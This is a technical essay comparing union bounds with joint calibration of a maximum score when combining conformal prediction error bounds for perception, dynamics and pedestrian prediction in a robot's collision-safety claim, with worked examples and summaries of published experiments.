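# Union bounds versus joint calibration for several learned components in one safety claim

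## The safety claim and the conformal bounds it rests on

A robot that moves among people often relies on several learned models at once. One model estimates where the robot is, another predicts how it will respond to its motor commands, and a third predicts where nearby people will walk. Each model makes errors, and a claim that the robot is safe has to account for all of these errors together. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a set of recorded past errors to calculate an upper limit on a model's error that holds with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey its use in autonomous systems in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The method appeals to them largely because it needs no assumptions about the learned model or the form of the data distribution.

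The basic method gives one limit for one error. A safety claim requires a single probability for the whole robot, so an engineer with three such limits has to combine them. The three main ways to do this differ in how far the robot must stay from people and in what recordings the engineer must collect. Comparing them requires a common example and a fairly precise statement of what a conformal limit guarantees.

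### A robot passes a pedestrian

Consider a robot that passes a pedestrian in a corridor. Treat both as discs seen from above, the robot with a radius of 0.25 m and the pedestrian with a radius of 0.30 m, and measure all positions on one fixed map. The two bodies touch when their centres come within 0.55 m of each other. Three errors enter the robot's plan for its next step:

- the perception error E₁, the distance between the robot's estimated and true current position;
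- the dynamics error E₂, the distance between the displacement that the dynamics model predicts for the step and the displacement that follows;
- the pedestrian error E₃, the distance between the pedestrian's predicted and true position at the end of the step.

The combination is realistic. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, evaluates a planner whose estimated collision risk depends on both localisation error and pedestrian-prediction error.

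Suppose the engineer has error radii q₁, q₂ and q₃, which are calibrated upper limits on the component errors E₁, E₂ and E₃. The planned gap is the distance between the robot's planned position and the pedestrian's predicted one. By the triangle inequality, the true gap is at least the planned gap minus the sum of the three errors. So if the planned gap exceeds 0.55 m + q₁ + q₂ + q₃, and every error stays within its radius, the true gap exceeds 0.55 m and there is no collision. With radii of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.20 m (invented numbers), the robot must plan a gap of more than 0.83 m.

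No probability has entered yet. It enters through the words "every error stays within its radius". Call it a miss when a true error exceeds its error radius. If the plan keeps the required gap, a collision cannot happen without at least one miss, and therefore

P(collision) ≤ P(at least one miss).

The right-hand side is one minus the joint coverage, which is the probability that all the radii hold at once. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the probability of collision, because a pedestrian who strays half a metre from the prediction, but away from the robot, produces a miss without a collision.

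Published planners use the same step. *Safe-Ballbot* (Vu and Nguyen, 2026) plans paths for a simulated robot that balances on a ball. It enlarges each obstacle by the robot's footprint radius of 0.25 m, a margin of 0.10 m for tracking error, and a conformal radius for the error in the obstacle's predicted position. The tracking margin was set empirically, so only the conformal radius has a stated probability. *SANDO* (2026) uses a fixed buffer, 0.3 m on the physical robot, and its guarantee holds as long as the buffer exceeds the worst combined estimation and tracking error. The step also works for constraints other than distance. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) allows any constraint function whose value changes by at most L per metre of prediction error, and requires the planner to satisfy the constraint with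 a margin of L times the error radius. For a plain distance constraint, L is 1.

Here, a larger error radius always makes the robot keep a larger gap. A planner that computes a collision probability from assumed error distributions can instead become less cautious when the assumed uncertainty grows. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* reports that overstating the uncertainty of both localisation and prediction spread the probability too thinly, so the planner computed a spuriously low collision risk and drove aggressively.

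The claim applies only when a plan with the required gap exists. Vu and Nguyen's planner cannot always find one, because the conformal radii grow along the planning horizon. It may then violate the constraint at a heavy penalty and flag that it did. When this happens, the deterministic step gives no protection. The running example assumes that the plan keeps the required gap throughout.

### Split conformal prediction

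We still need to find the radii. We consider the pedestrian error alone, with an allowed miss rate α of, say, 0.05. Nearly all of this robotics work uses the variant called split conformal prediction, which works as follows.

1. Train the pedestrian predictor on one set of recorded encounters, then freeze it.
2. Take n further encounters that played no part in the training.
3. Compute a nonconformity score for each, a number that measures how wrong the predictor was. Here the score is the distance E₃ between predicted and true position.
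4. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the error radius q₃.

With 99 encounters and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. With 19 encounters, k is 19 and the radius is the largest recorded error. With fewer than 19, k exceeds the number of errors, and the only valid radius is infinite. In general, a finite radius requires n ≥ (1−α)/α, as Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey.

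The conformal guarantee is that a new encounter's error stays within q₃ with probability at least 1−α. The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the n recorded ones, and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks. It is at most q₃ exactly when at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, which means its rank is at most k. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. With 99 calibration encounters, the probability is exactly 95/100. Ties can raise the probability but not lower it.

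Coverage also has an upper limit. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that without ties it exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so a single conformal bound is hardly conservative in probability. The bound may still be very large in metres, because a poor predictor has large calibration errors, and these produce a large radius. Any serious conservatism in the probability has to come from a later step, when the engineer combines bounds or goes from the probability of a miss to that of a collision.

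The condition that "nothing distinguishes" the new encounter has an exact form. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent. Several things can break the condition:

- Training on the calibration encounters breaks it, since a model's errors on its own training data tend to be too small.
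- So does a change in the surroundings. Vu and Nguyen give the example of a different crowd density, which calls for recalibration.
- The robot itself can break it, if people walk differently around it than they did in the recordings.

Lindemann and colleagues avoid the last problem in their pedestrian planner by assuming that the robot's actions do not alter the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. The running example relies on the same assumption, which is probably its most fragile.

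### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that its probability is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new encounter. If an engineer repeatedly collected 99 new encounters, computed a radius from them and tested it on one more, the radius would hold at least 95% of the time over many repetitions. In practice, an engineer calibrates once and keeps the radius, which may cover somewhat more or less than 95% of future encounters.

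If the n encounters are independent, there are no ties and (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, the coverage of a calibrated radius follows a Beta distribution with mean 1−α and variance α(1−α)/(n+2), according to Angelopoulos and colleagues. At α = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points for 99 encounters and 0.7 for 999. An engineer with 99 encounters could easily end up with a radius that covers only 93% of cases and have no way of knowing.

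A calibration-conditional guarantee addresses this by ensuring that, with confidence 1−β over the draw of the calibration set, the radius covers at least 1−α of new cases. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes one way to get this guarantee, which is to raise the level of the threshold from 1−α to 1−α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). For 1,000 encounters and α = β = 0.05, the level rises from 0.95 to about 0.989, a considerable increase, though sharper formulas require less. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) gives this kind of guarantee for a robot's perception system, calibrated over independent environments.

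Neither kind of guarantee holds scene by scene. A radius with 95% coverage overall might miss 2% of the time in empty corridors and 15% of the time in a busy lobby. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which calibrates predictions of object motion, states this limitation and adds that its guarantee is not conditional on an accepted update either. Similarly, in the gap test, if a robot accepts some plans and rejects others, the conformal bound limits how often it both accepts a plan and has a miss. Misses could be more frequent among the accepted plans.

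### Time steps and whole runs

In this example, the run past the pedestrian lasts 20 time steps. At each step, the robot makes a new estimate of its position, predicts its own next displacement and the pedestrian's next position, and checks the gap between them.

The time steps in a long recording can't be treated as separate calibration examples, because the rank argument requires examples to be exchangeable. If the pedestrian has turned away from the predicted path at step 7, the prediction at step 8 is likely to be off as well, and errors tend to grow with the length of a forecast. Reordering the steps would destroy these patterns, so the steps are not exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, calibrating on full trajectories drawn independently of one another.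 Each trajectory then counts as one calibration example, or calibration episode.

This does not restrict what happens within an episode. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, calibrate the error of a robot's state estimate in this way, and they point out that errors within an episode may depend on the state and on the episode's history. They require the calibration episodes and the future episode to be exchangeable and to come from the same closed-loop process. Changing the controller between calibration and deployment could therefore invalidate the bound, even if the estimator stays the same.

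With n episodes, the engineer can pick one component and one step, such as perception at step 7. Each episode gives one error score, and the new run will give another. These n+1 scores are exchangeable because the runs are, so split conformal prediction gives a radius for that component at that step.

In practice, people often take more than one example from each run. Vu and Nguyen recorded 200 independent obstacle trajectories and applied their predictor at 20 random instants on each, giving 4,000 sets of scores. They acknowledge that scores from the same trajectory are correlated and that exchangeability is only approximate. On separate test data, coverage at each step was between 0.893 and 0.910, against a target of 0.90, which suggests that average coverage is close to the target for obstacles of this kind. But because correlated scores carry less information than independent ones, the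 calibrated radii probably vary more from one calibration set to another than they would with 4,000 independent sets of scores.

### From three bounds to sixty

If each of the three error radii has a miss rate of exactly 5% at a single time step, then in 100 typical runs the perception, dynamics and pedestrian-predictor radii each miss in five. All three hold together in 95 runs if the misses fall in the same five runs, but in only 85 if they fall in fifteen different runs. If the misses are independent, the joint coverage is 0.95³, or about 85.7%. The three separate guarantees are compatible with all of these cases, so the highest joint coverage they can guarantee on their own is 85%.

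Each bound certifies its own event, but the robot relies on all the bounds holding at once. *PASC* (2026) describes the same mismatch in language-processing pipelines with several learned stages, where calibrating each stage at 1−α certifies a different event from the one the deployed pipeline depends on. The mismatch also arises across time. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), which bounds the error of a learned dynamics model, notes that a bound for each step is not enough for a whole trajectory, because the errors at different steps can be correlated in any way.

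A full run has three errors at each of 20 steps, so it needs 60 bounds. If each bound has a 5% miss rate, a run contains three misses on average, regardless of how the errors depend on one another. But the joint coverage, the probability that all 60 bounds hold, can be anywhere from 0 to 95% depending on how the misses overlap. It is 95% if all 60 misses always coincide and 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%, if they are independent. It can be zero because as few as 20 events with a probability of 5% each can together cover every possible run.

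The safety claim requires α = 0.05 for the whole run, which means a probability of at most 5% that any of the 60 bounds fails in a way that matters for safety. One option is to keep the 60 bounds separate, give each a much smaller miss rate and add the rates with the union bound. A second is to calibrate one threshold on the maximum score, which is the largest of the 60 errors in an episode after dividing each by a suitable scale. The third is to calibrate the safety margin itself, the clearance between robot and pedestrian, without a separate radius for each error.

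## The case for separate bounds joined by a union bound

The simplest option is to keep every bound separate and add up the miss rates. Its main strength is that the engineer does not need to know how the errors of the three components are related.

### Boole's inequality for three misses

Take a single time step, with one error radius for each component. Write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the events that the perception, dynamics and pedestrian errors exceed their radii. Boole's inequality, which engineers usually call the union bound, is

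P(M₁ or M₂ or M₃) ≤ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + P(M₃).

To prove it, let N be the number of misses in the step. N is the sum of three indicators, each equal to 1 if its miss occurs and 0 otherwise. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even if the terms are dependent, so the mean of N equals the right-hand side. N is at least 1 whenever a miss occurs, so the probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the mean of N.

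The proof assumes nothing about the dependence between the misses, and it holds whether or not the components share calibration data. Each P(Mᵢ) averages over the calibration draw as well as the new encounter, so all three events belong to one random experiment, in which the engineers record the data, compute the radii and then run the robot. If they calibrate all three components on the same runs, the radii will be correlated and the misses probably will be too, but the means still add. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly lists the usual correction based on this inequality among methods that presume independence, although the proof in its own appendix never uses independence.

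That correction is the Bonferroni split, which gives each of m bounds the miss rate α/m. Unequal shares are just as valid if they add up to α. With α = 0.05, each of three bounds gets 1/60, or about 1.67%, and each of the 60 bounds in a full run gets 1/1200, or about 0.083%. Such small rates need a lot of data. Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2025) note in *Batch Predictive Inference* that the same correction for m simultaneous predictions gives only a trivial answer without roughly m/α calibration examples.

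### When misses never coincide

The proof also shows that the two sides of the inequality differ by the mean number of misses beyond the first in the same step. If two misses never occur together, the union bound is exact.

Perception might fail only in dim corridors, the dynamics model only on wet floors, and the pedestrian predictor only in busy lobbies. *Confidence regions for univariate and multivariate data using permutation tests* (2021) describes the Bonferroni correction as the extreme case in which errors never happen at the same time.

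Even with conformal calibration, the components can miss on different runs, which makes the union bound nearly exact. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of run, and each component makes large errors on only one kind, different for each component. With 59 calibration runs and a miss rate of 1/60 per component, each component's radius is its largest recorded error. Almost every calibration set contains all three kinds of run, so each radius is one of its component's large errors, and no new run can produce two misses. The probability of at least one miss is then within a billionth of 5%, the sum of the three miss rates. An engineer who knows only those rates can't exclude this arrangement, so any figure below their sum would be wrong for some robot unless it relied on some knowledge of how the misses depend on one another.

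At the other extreme, all the misses fall in the same runs. The probability of at least one miss can never be lower than the largest single miss rate, because a miss by that component already counts. If p₁, …, pₘ are the actual miss rates, then

max(p₁, …, pₘ) ≤ P(at least one miss) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₘ).

The probability that at least one component misses is at least the largest single miss rate and at most the sum of the miss rates, capped at 1. These are the Fréchet limits, and the probability can equal either one, depending on how the misses are related. The union bound can therefore overstate the risk by a factor of at most three for three components with equal miss rates, and by up to 60 for 60 such components.

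Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, gives the same limits for joint coverage and notes that the Bonferroni correction is the lower one. Sun treats this as a weakness because, for a forecast over 20 time steps at 95% joint coverage, each step needs the 99.75% quantile of its errors, and the resulting intervals are often too wide to be informative. This criticism is fair for forecasts, where neighbouring steps tend to go wrong together, but it applies less to three components that fail for different reasons.

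### What independence would gain

An engineer who believes that the misses are independent can use a slightly larger miss rate for each bound. If each has miss rate a, all m bounds hold with probability (1−a)^m. Setting this equal to 1−α gives the Šidák level,

a = 1 − (1−α)^(1/m).

For α = 0.05 and three bounds, the Šidák level is 1.695% and the Bonferroni level is 1.667%. For 60 bounds, they are 0.0855% and 0.0833%. At this α, the Šidák level is less than 2.6% higher in relative terms for any number of bounds.

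In practice, the difference often disappears. Timans and colleagues predicted several quantities at once on three datasets, with a joint coverage target of 90%. The two corrections gave identical average interval widths with 3 and with 16 quantities, because a conformal radius is always one of the recorded errors and both levels round up to the same rank for those two datasets. With 8 quantities, the Šidák level reduced the average width from 7.18 to 6.98.

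The small gain from the Šidák rate is valid only if the misses coincide often enough. If each of three misses has the Šidák rate of 1.695% and no two ever coincide, the probability of at least one is 5.09%, which is slightly over 5% and makes the claim of 5% false.

Independence is sufficient for the Šidák level but not necessary. Timans and colleagues show that a form of positive dependence, called positive lower orthant dependence, is also enough. It requires that, for every choice of limits x₁, …, xₘ,

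P(E₁ ≤ x₁, …, Eₘ ≤ xₘ) ≥ P(E₁ ≤ x₁) × … × P(Eₘ ≤ xₘ).

In words, the errors are all small together at least as often as if they were independent. This is plausible for a robot if difficult scenes make every component worse. But a robot may also slow down in a crowd, and then its dynamics error shrinks as the pedestrian error grows. The engineer needs joint data to find out which effect dominates, and that data can tighten the bounds far more than the Šidák level does.

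The correlations don't matter in one well-known case. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) restates Šidák's 1967 theorem that if the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, the probability that all their absolute values stay within fixed limits is at least the product of the separate probabilities. Conformal prediction makes no such assumption, so the theorem is of little help here. On balance, the plain Bonferroni split seems the better choice, since the Šidák level gains almost nothing and adds an assumption that someone would have to defend.

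### Confidence failures add up too

The sums so far use marginal miss rates. A calibration-conditional bound for component i instead has a miss rate αᵢ and a probability βᵢ that its calibration set gives a bound with a higher miss rate. Boole's inequality applies to both, so with probability at least 1 − Σβᵢ over the calibration sets, the chance that any component misses is at most Σαᵢ.

1. Call a calibration set bad if the radius it produces misses more often than αᵢ. The probability that at least one of the three sets is bad is at most β₁ + β₂ + β₃.
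2. If none of them is bad, the probability of at least one miss in a new run is at most α₁ + α₂ + α₃.

So three certificates that each bound a miss rate at 1.67% with 95% confidence together bound the total miss rate at 5% with only 85% confidence. Independent calibration sets would raise that confidence to 85.7%, so independence again helps very little.

To restore 95% confidence overall, each team can work at βᵢ = 1/60. This requires a relatively small increase in the correction to the threshold level. In the simple formula from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, the correction is proportional to √ln(1/β), so reducing β from 0.05 to 1/60 enlarges it by about 17%.

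Teams can also combine guarantees of different kinds. A radius that misses at most αᵢ of the time with confidence 1−βᵢ has a marginal miss rate of at most αᵢ + βᵢ, so it adds αᵢ + βᵢ to the sum of marginal miss rates. A proven worst-case bound adds zero.

### Separate teams and separate data

The union bound requires only a radius and a miss rate from each component, so nobody has to record all the components' errors in the same run. This suits the way companies build robots. The perception team can drive a robot through an empty building while a motion-capture system records its true position. The dynamics team can log commanded and actual displacements, and the pedestrian team can use footage from a camera above a lobby.

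Each team can also choose its own nonconformity score. The perception team might divide its errors by the model's own estimate of uncertainty, while the pedestrian team uses plain distance. The planner needs a radius in metres from each team, but nobody has to decide how many centimetres of perception error are as bad as ten centimetres of pedestrian error.

The separate radii also show how much each component contributes to the margin. In the running example, the pedestrian radius accounts for 0.20 m of the 0.28 m that the robot adds to the contact distance, so a better predictor would probably save more space than a better localiser.

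Adding the miss rates assumes that they all refer to the same future runs. If a dynamics radius was calibrated on a dry test track, its miss rate is not valid in a wet corridor, and neither is a total that includes it, even if the other two miss rates are sound. Someone still has to check that each team's data are exchangeable with what the robot will encounter in use.

Separate bounds may be most useful when a component changes. Suppose the pedestrian team releases a new predictor. The team calibrates a new q₃ at the old miss rate, the planner adopts the new radius, and the total bound remains 5%. The other two teams don't have to do anything, provided the inputs to their components don't change.

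That proviso can fail in two ways. The more obvious is that one component may feed directly into another. If the pedestrian predictor uses positions reported by the robot's own perception model, a new perception model changes the predictor's inputs, and the old q₃ loses its guarantee until the team recalibrates it on the new model's outputs.

The other way is through the robot's behaviour. A smaller pedestrian radius lets the robot pass closer and perhaps faster, so its cameras see different views and its wheels run at different speeds. The perception and dynamics errors may then follow new distributions even though neither model has changed. Jahanshahi and Chen's requirement that calibration and deployment share one closed-loop process also applies here. Recertifying a single component is therefore most convincing when the other components' errors depend little on how the robot drives.

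### A union over time steps

Two published systems each apply a union bound within a single learned component and treat the robot's own dynamics as known. They therefore don't test a sum of bounds across perception, dynamics and pedestrian prediction, but they do show the drawbacks and potential benefits of adding bounds.

Lindemann and colleagues apply the union bound over time steps in their pedestrian planner. The planner is a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then replans from new observations. The user chooses a total failure probability δ, corresponding to α, and a mission length of T steps. Each radius gets a miss rate of δ/T. The score at each step is the largest prediction error over all pedestrians, so extra pedestrians add no terms to the sum.

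Which T radii enter the sum depends on how the robot plans. A robot that plans only once relies on T forecasts, all made at time zero, for successively later steps. A robot that replans relies on T one-step forecasts, each made just before the robot acts on it. Its planner also avoids the regions around longer-range forecasts, but the robot never carries out those later parts of the plan, so the proof doesn't need their radii to hold. The sum therefore has T terms however far ahead the robot looks. The guarantee does require the planner to find a solution at every step.

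Lindemann and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with three pedestrians, using 2,000 trajectories for calibration and 500 for testing. With δ = 0.05 and T = 20, each radius was allowed a miss rate of 0.25%, so it was set to the 1,996th smallest of the 2,000 recorded errors. Replanning reduced the average path cost, which included a penalty on speed, from 414 to 367.1. The versions with and without replanning split δ in the same way, so the reduction came from more recent forecasts rather than a less conservative union bound.

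All 20 forecasts from time zero stayed within their radii in 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, against a guarantee of 95%. If each forecast has a miss rate of 0.25%, the Fréchet limits on the expected number of trajectories with a miss are 1.25, if the misses always coincide, and 25, if they never do. The observed number was two. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that misses at different time steps mostly fell in the same trajectories, in which case the union bound counted those trajectories many times.

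The other test put a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians. The drive lasted 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues had only 1,500 calibration trajectories and divided δ by 30 instead of 60. Their theorem then gives 95% joint coverage for 30 steps. Over all 60 steps, the same per-step miss rates add up to 10%.

They made two further compromises. For each forecast length they used the smallest of the radii calibrated at different times, and they let the planner relax the safety constraint where its model of the car didn't match the simulator. The theorem does not strictly cover the result, but the car violated the safety distance in only one of 100 runs, and 99.985% of the one-step forecasts stayed within their radii, against a target of 99.83%. Lindemann and colleagues name the union over time steps as a possible source of conservatism.

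### A union over regions of the state space

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use a union bound with far fewer terms and gain more from it. They observe that perception errors often depend on where the system is or how fast it moves. A single radius for all states must be large enough for the worst state, so they divide the state space into M regions and give each its own radius.

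The method has four steps:

1. For each calibration run and each region, take the largest perception error that occurs while the system is in that region.
2. Calibrate a radius for each region on these scores, with a miss rate of α/M.
3. Add the M miss rates. With probability at least 1−α, every perception error in a new run stays within the radius of the region where it occurs.
4. Treat the radii as hard limits and compute reachable sets, which are sets that must contain the system's true state at each time step.

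Because each regional score already takes the maximum over time, the union has M terms regardless of the length of the run.

Using more regions (a larger M) allows smaller radii where perception works well, but it also reduces each region's share of α, which moves every radius closer to the largest errors in its region. With 1,500 calibration runs and α = 0.05, a single region would use the 1,426th smallest score, while each of seven regions would use the 1,491st.

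Waite and colleagues used a search algorithm to place the boundaries between regions. Their better objective favours small radii in regions that the system visits often and, above all, early in a run, because early errors grow as the calculation proceeds. They used 500 runs to choose the regions and kept the other 1,500 for calibration, so that the choice of regions would not invalidate the guarantee.

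Waite and colleagues tested their bounds on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A neural network estimated the car's position from images, while the controller received the true velocity. They added blur that was absent from the training images and made the network's errors differ sharply between positions. They compared their bounds with the time-based method of Cleaveland and colleagues, which calibrates one threshold for a whole trajectory and weights each time step separately. All the bounds had to hold jointly over 90 steps with 95% probability.

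The table gives the largest reachable set over the 90 steps, where smaller is better. The car's whole range of positions is 1.8 units wide. The time-based method gave 0.225.

| Number of regions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal regions | 0.939 | 0.883 | 0.406 | 0.230 | 0.520 | 0.251 | 0.203 |
| Optimised regions (genetic search, early steps weighted) | – | 0.456 | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.154 | 0.115 |

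With optimised boundaries, each added region shrank the reachable set, even though the union bound had to cover more regions. With three or more regions, the set was smaller than the time-based one, and with seven it was about half the size. Equal regions did much worse, and going from four to five of them more than doubled the set. Where the boundaries are placed evidently matters at least as much as how many there are. Waite and colleagues stopped at seven regions, so it remains unknown for this system how many optimised regions it would take before the growing union outweighed the benefit of adding more.

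The smaller sets took longer to compute. Verification with seven optimised regions took 5,249 seconds on average, compared with 1,044 seconds for the time-based method. It took longer because a reachable set that overlaps several regions splits into branches, which the software must follow separately.

This experiment is probably the best evidence that a union bound need not produce a conservative safety claim. Using separate bounds lost some probability but allowed smaller radii, which more than made up for the loss. However, the gain came from adapting the radii to the state, which a single maximum score with a different scale for each region could in principle also do. The experiment therefore supports regional bounds more directly than it supports adding their miss rates.

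The design also illustrates the engineering argument and its limits. Waite and colleagues describe their error bounds as an interface between perception and verification, because the software that computes the reachable sets needs the regional radii but no model of the camera or the images. They could also reuse a controller that earlier work had trained and verified with exact position measurements. But they recorded all 4,000 trajectories with that controller in the loop, and their guarantee depends on this, so a new controller would require new perception data.

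## The case for one calibrated maximum over components and time steps

The union bound has to allow for the worst case, in which misses never coincide. An engineer who has recorded all the errors together can avoid that assumption by taking each episode's maximum score across components and time steps and applying split conformal prediction once to those maxima. The resulting probability is the joint coverage.

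### From sixty errors to one score

Number the errors in the safety claim from 1 to m, where m is 60 for the run past the pedestrian. For each error Eⱼ, fix a scale sⱼ, a positive constant in the same unit as the error. The maximum score of an episode is

R = max(E₁/s₁, …, Eₘ/sₘ).

The method rests on an identity. For any number q,

Eⱼ ≤ q·sⱼ for every j, exactly when R ≤ q.

To prove it, suppose first that R ≤ q. Every ratio Eⱼ/sⱼ is at most R, so it is at most q, and multiplying by sⱼ > 0 gives Eⱼ ≤ q·sⱼ. Conversely, if Eⱼ ≤ q·sⱼ for every j, then every ratio is at most q, including the largest one, R.

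The two statements describe the same event, so they have the same probability. Bounding R therefore bounds all 60 errors.

Bounding R is a standard conformal problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that split conformal prediction allows an almost unlimited choice of score, and the largest of 60 ratios is as good a score as a single distance. Suppose the n calibration episodes and the new episode are exchangeable, and the engineer fixed the scales without looking at any of them. The same formula turns every episode into its score, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Let q be the calibration score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The rank argument then gives

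1−α ≤ P(all m errors lie within q times their scales) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

The upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal, as it does for a single error. Under that assumption, with 99 episodes and α = 0.05, the joint coverage of all 60 bounds is exactly 95%.

### Why dependence within an episode does no harm

The guarantee holds however the errors within an episode depend on one another, across components as well as time steps, because each episode counts as a single example. For instance, a bad position estimate may worsen the pedestrian forecast, and a wet floor may affect every dynamics error in the run.

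The dependence among the ratios affects the size of the radii. If all 60 ratios in an episode were always equal, their maximum would equal any one of them, and q would be no larger than the threshold for a single error. If the large ratios fell in different episodes, more episodes would have a high maximum and q would rise. The calibration scores already reflect the pattern that holds for this robot.

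Probably the best argument for calibrating a single maximum score is that the radii adjust to the dependence between components, which keeps joint coverage close to 1−α. Separate bounds use the same radii whatever the dependence, so their true joint coverage varies. An engineer who has promised a miss rate of 5% would usually prefer the maximum score, because any excess coverage from separate bounds makes the robot keep a larger gap than the claim requires.

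The engineer also doesn't have to model how the errors depend on each other. Some statistical methods do this with a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) points out that the copula methods it reviews don't define a conformal score, so they don't guarantee coverage for a finite sample. The maximum score does provide that guarantee, but it doesn't show which errors tend to occur together.

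### Nine episodes worked through

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the learned models and the controller, list every error that the safety claim depends on, and choose a scale for each.
2. Record n further episodes and measure every listed error in each of them.
3. In each episode, divide every error by its scale and keep the largest ratio as the score.
4. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold q. If this rank exceeds n, q is infinite.
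5. Multiply q by each scale to get the error radii.

This example uses nine invented episodes of the robot passing the pedestrian, with α = 0.1. The scales are 4 cm for perception, 2 cm for dynamics and 20 cm for the pedestrian predictor. They are the same at all 20 time steps, so only each component's largest error in each episode matters. The table gives these errors in centimetres, with the scaled errors in brackets.

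| Episode | Perception | Dynamics | Pedestrian | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 (0.70) | 1.0 (0.50) | 12 (0.60) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3.2 (0.80) | 1.8 (0.90) | 14 (0.70) | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.0 (0.50) | 1.2 (0.60) | 22 (1.10) | 1.10 |
| 4 | 4.2 (1.05) | 1.4 (0.70) | 18 (0.90) | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.6 (0.40) | 1.6 (0.80) | 15 (0.75) | 0.80 |
| 6 | 3.0 (0.75) | 1.1 (0.55) | 25 (1.25) | 1.25 |
| 7 | 2.4 (0.60) | 2.3 (1.15) | 16 (0.80) | 1.15 |
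| 8 | 3.8 (0.95) | 1.3 (0.65) | 17 (0.85) | 0.95 |
| 9 | 2.2 (0.55) | 0.9 (0.45) | 20 (1.00) | 1.00 |

The rank is ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth-ranked score, 1.25, from episode 6. Without ties, a tenth episode is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks last. The joint coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

Multiplying 1.25 by the scales gives error radii of 5.0 cm for perception, 2.5 cm for dynamics and 25 cm for the pedestrian. They add up to 32.5 cm, so the robot must plan a gap of more than 0.875 m at every step. If it does, the probability of a collision during the run is at most 10%.

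One pedestrian error determined all three radii, so the perception radius is 5.0 cm even though the largest perception error in the table was 4.2 cm. A component that has large errors relative to its scale enlarges the radii of the others, so the choice of scales matters. Without scales, the pedestrian error would be the largest in every episode, all three radii would be 25 cm, and the required gap would be 1.30 m. *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* describes the same effect in general terms, with the quantity that has the largest errors determining the whole region and making it too large for the other quantities.

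However, adding a component may not widen the bounds on the others. If the engineer deletes the dynamics column, the ninth-ranked score is still 1.25, so including dynamics leaves the other two radii unchanged. An additional error can never lower a score, but it raises the threshold only if it is the largest in enough episodes. By contrast, every additional bound in a Bonferroni split reduces the share of α left for the others. Nine episodes would also be too few for that split, because each component would need a tenth-ranked error.

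### Time steps, sensors and pedestrians

Published work has gradually included more errors in the maximum. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues starts with an example that has only two. A simulated robot must come within 0.6 of two locations, at time steps 5 and 15, and it knows each location only from a noisy sensor. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors. If the calibrated threshold is C, the planner brings the robot within 0.6 − C of each measured location. By the triangle inequality, the robot is then within 0.6 of each true location whenever both sensor errors are at most C. Lindemann and colleagues repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three sample sizes, with a target of 95% for keeping both errors within the threshold. Both errors stayed within it in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration episodes, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With 500 repetitions,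 chance produces deviations of about one percentage point, so these results are consistent with the theorem.

The survey's next example is a Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state from noisy measurements. Its usual error formulas assume linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Lindemann and colleagues instead use the largest estimation error over all T steps of a run as the score. The threshold then bounds the errors at all steps simultaneously, even if the dynamics are nonlinear and the noise isn't Gaussian. They warn that the steps with the largest errors can dominate this maximum, so they add scales.

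They treat pedestrian forecasts the same way. The T forecast errors that appeared in the union over time steps now share one threshold, so there is no need to divide α by T. If there are N pedestrians, the maximum runs over all T × N combinations of step and pedestrian, each with its own scale. With 20 steps and four pedestrians, one threshold yields 80 radii. A pedestrian whose path is hard to predict can have a large radius without making the other pedestrians' radii equally large.

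The components can be parts of one person's body instead of several pedestrians. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) predicts where a person's joints will be over several future steps. Its default method calibrates a separate threshold for each joint and step, so each guarantee covers only that joint at that step. For comparison, it also calibrates a single threshold on the maximum over all joints and steps. The resulting guarantee covers the entire predicted motion, which a robot needs if it has to avoid the whole person.

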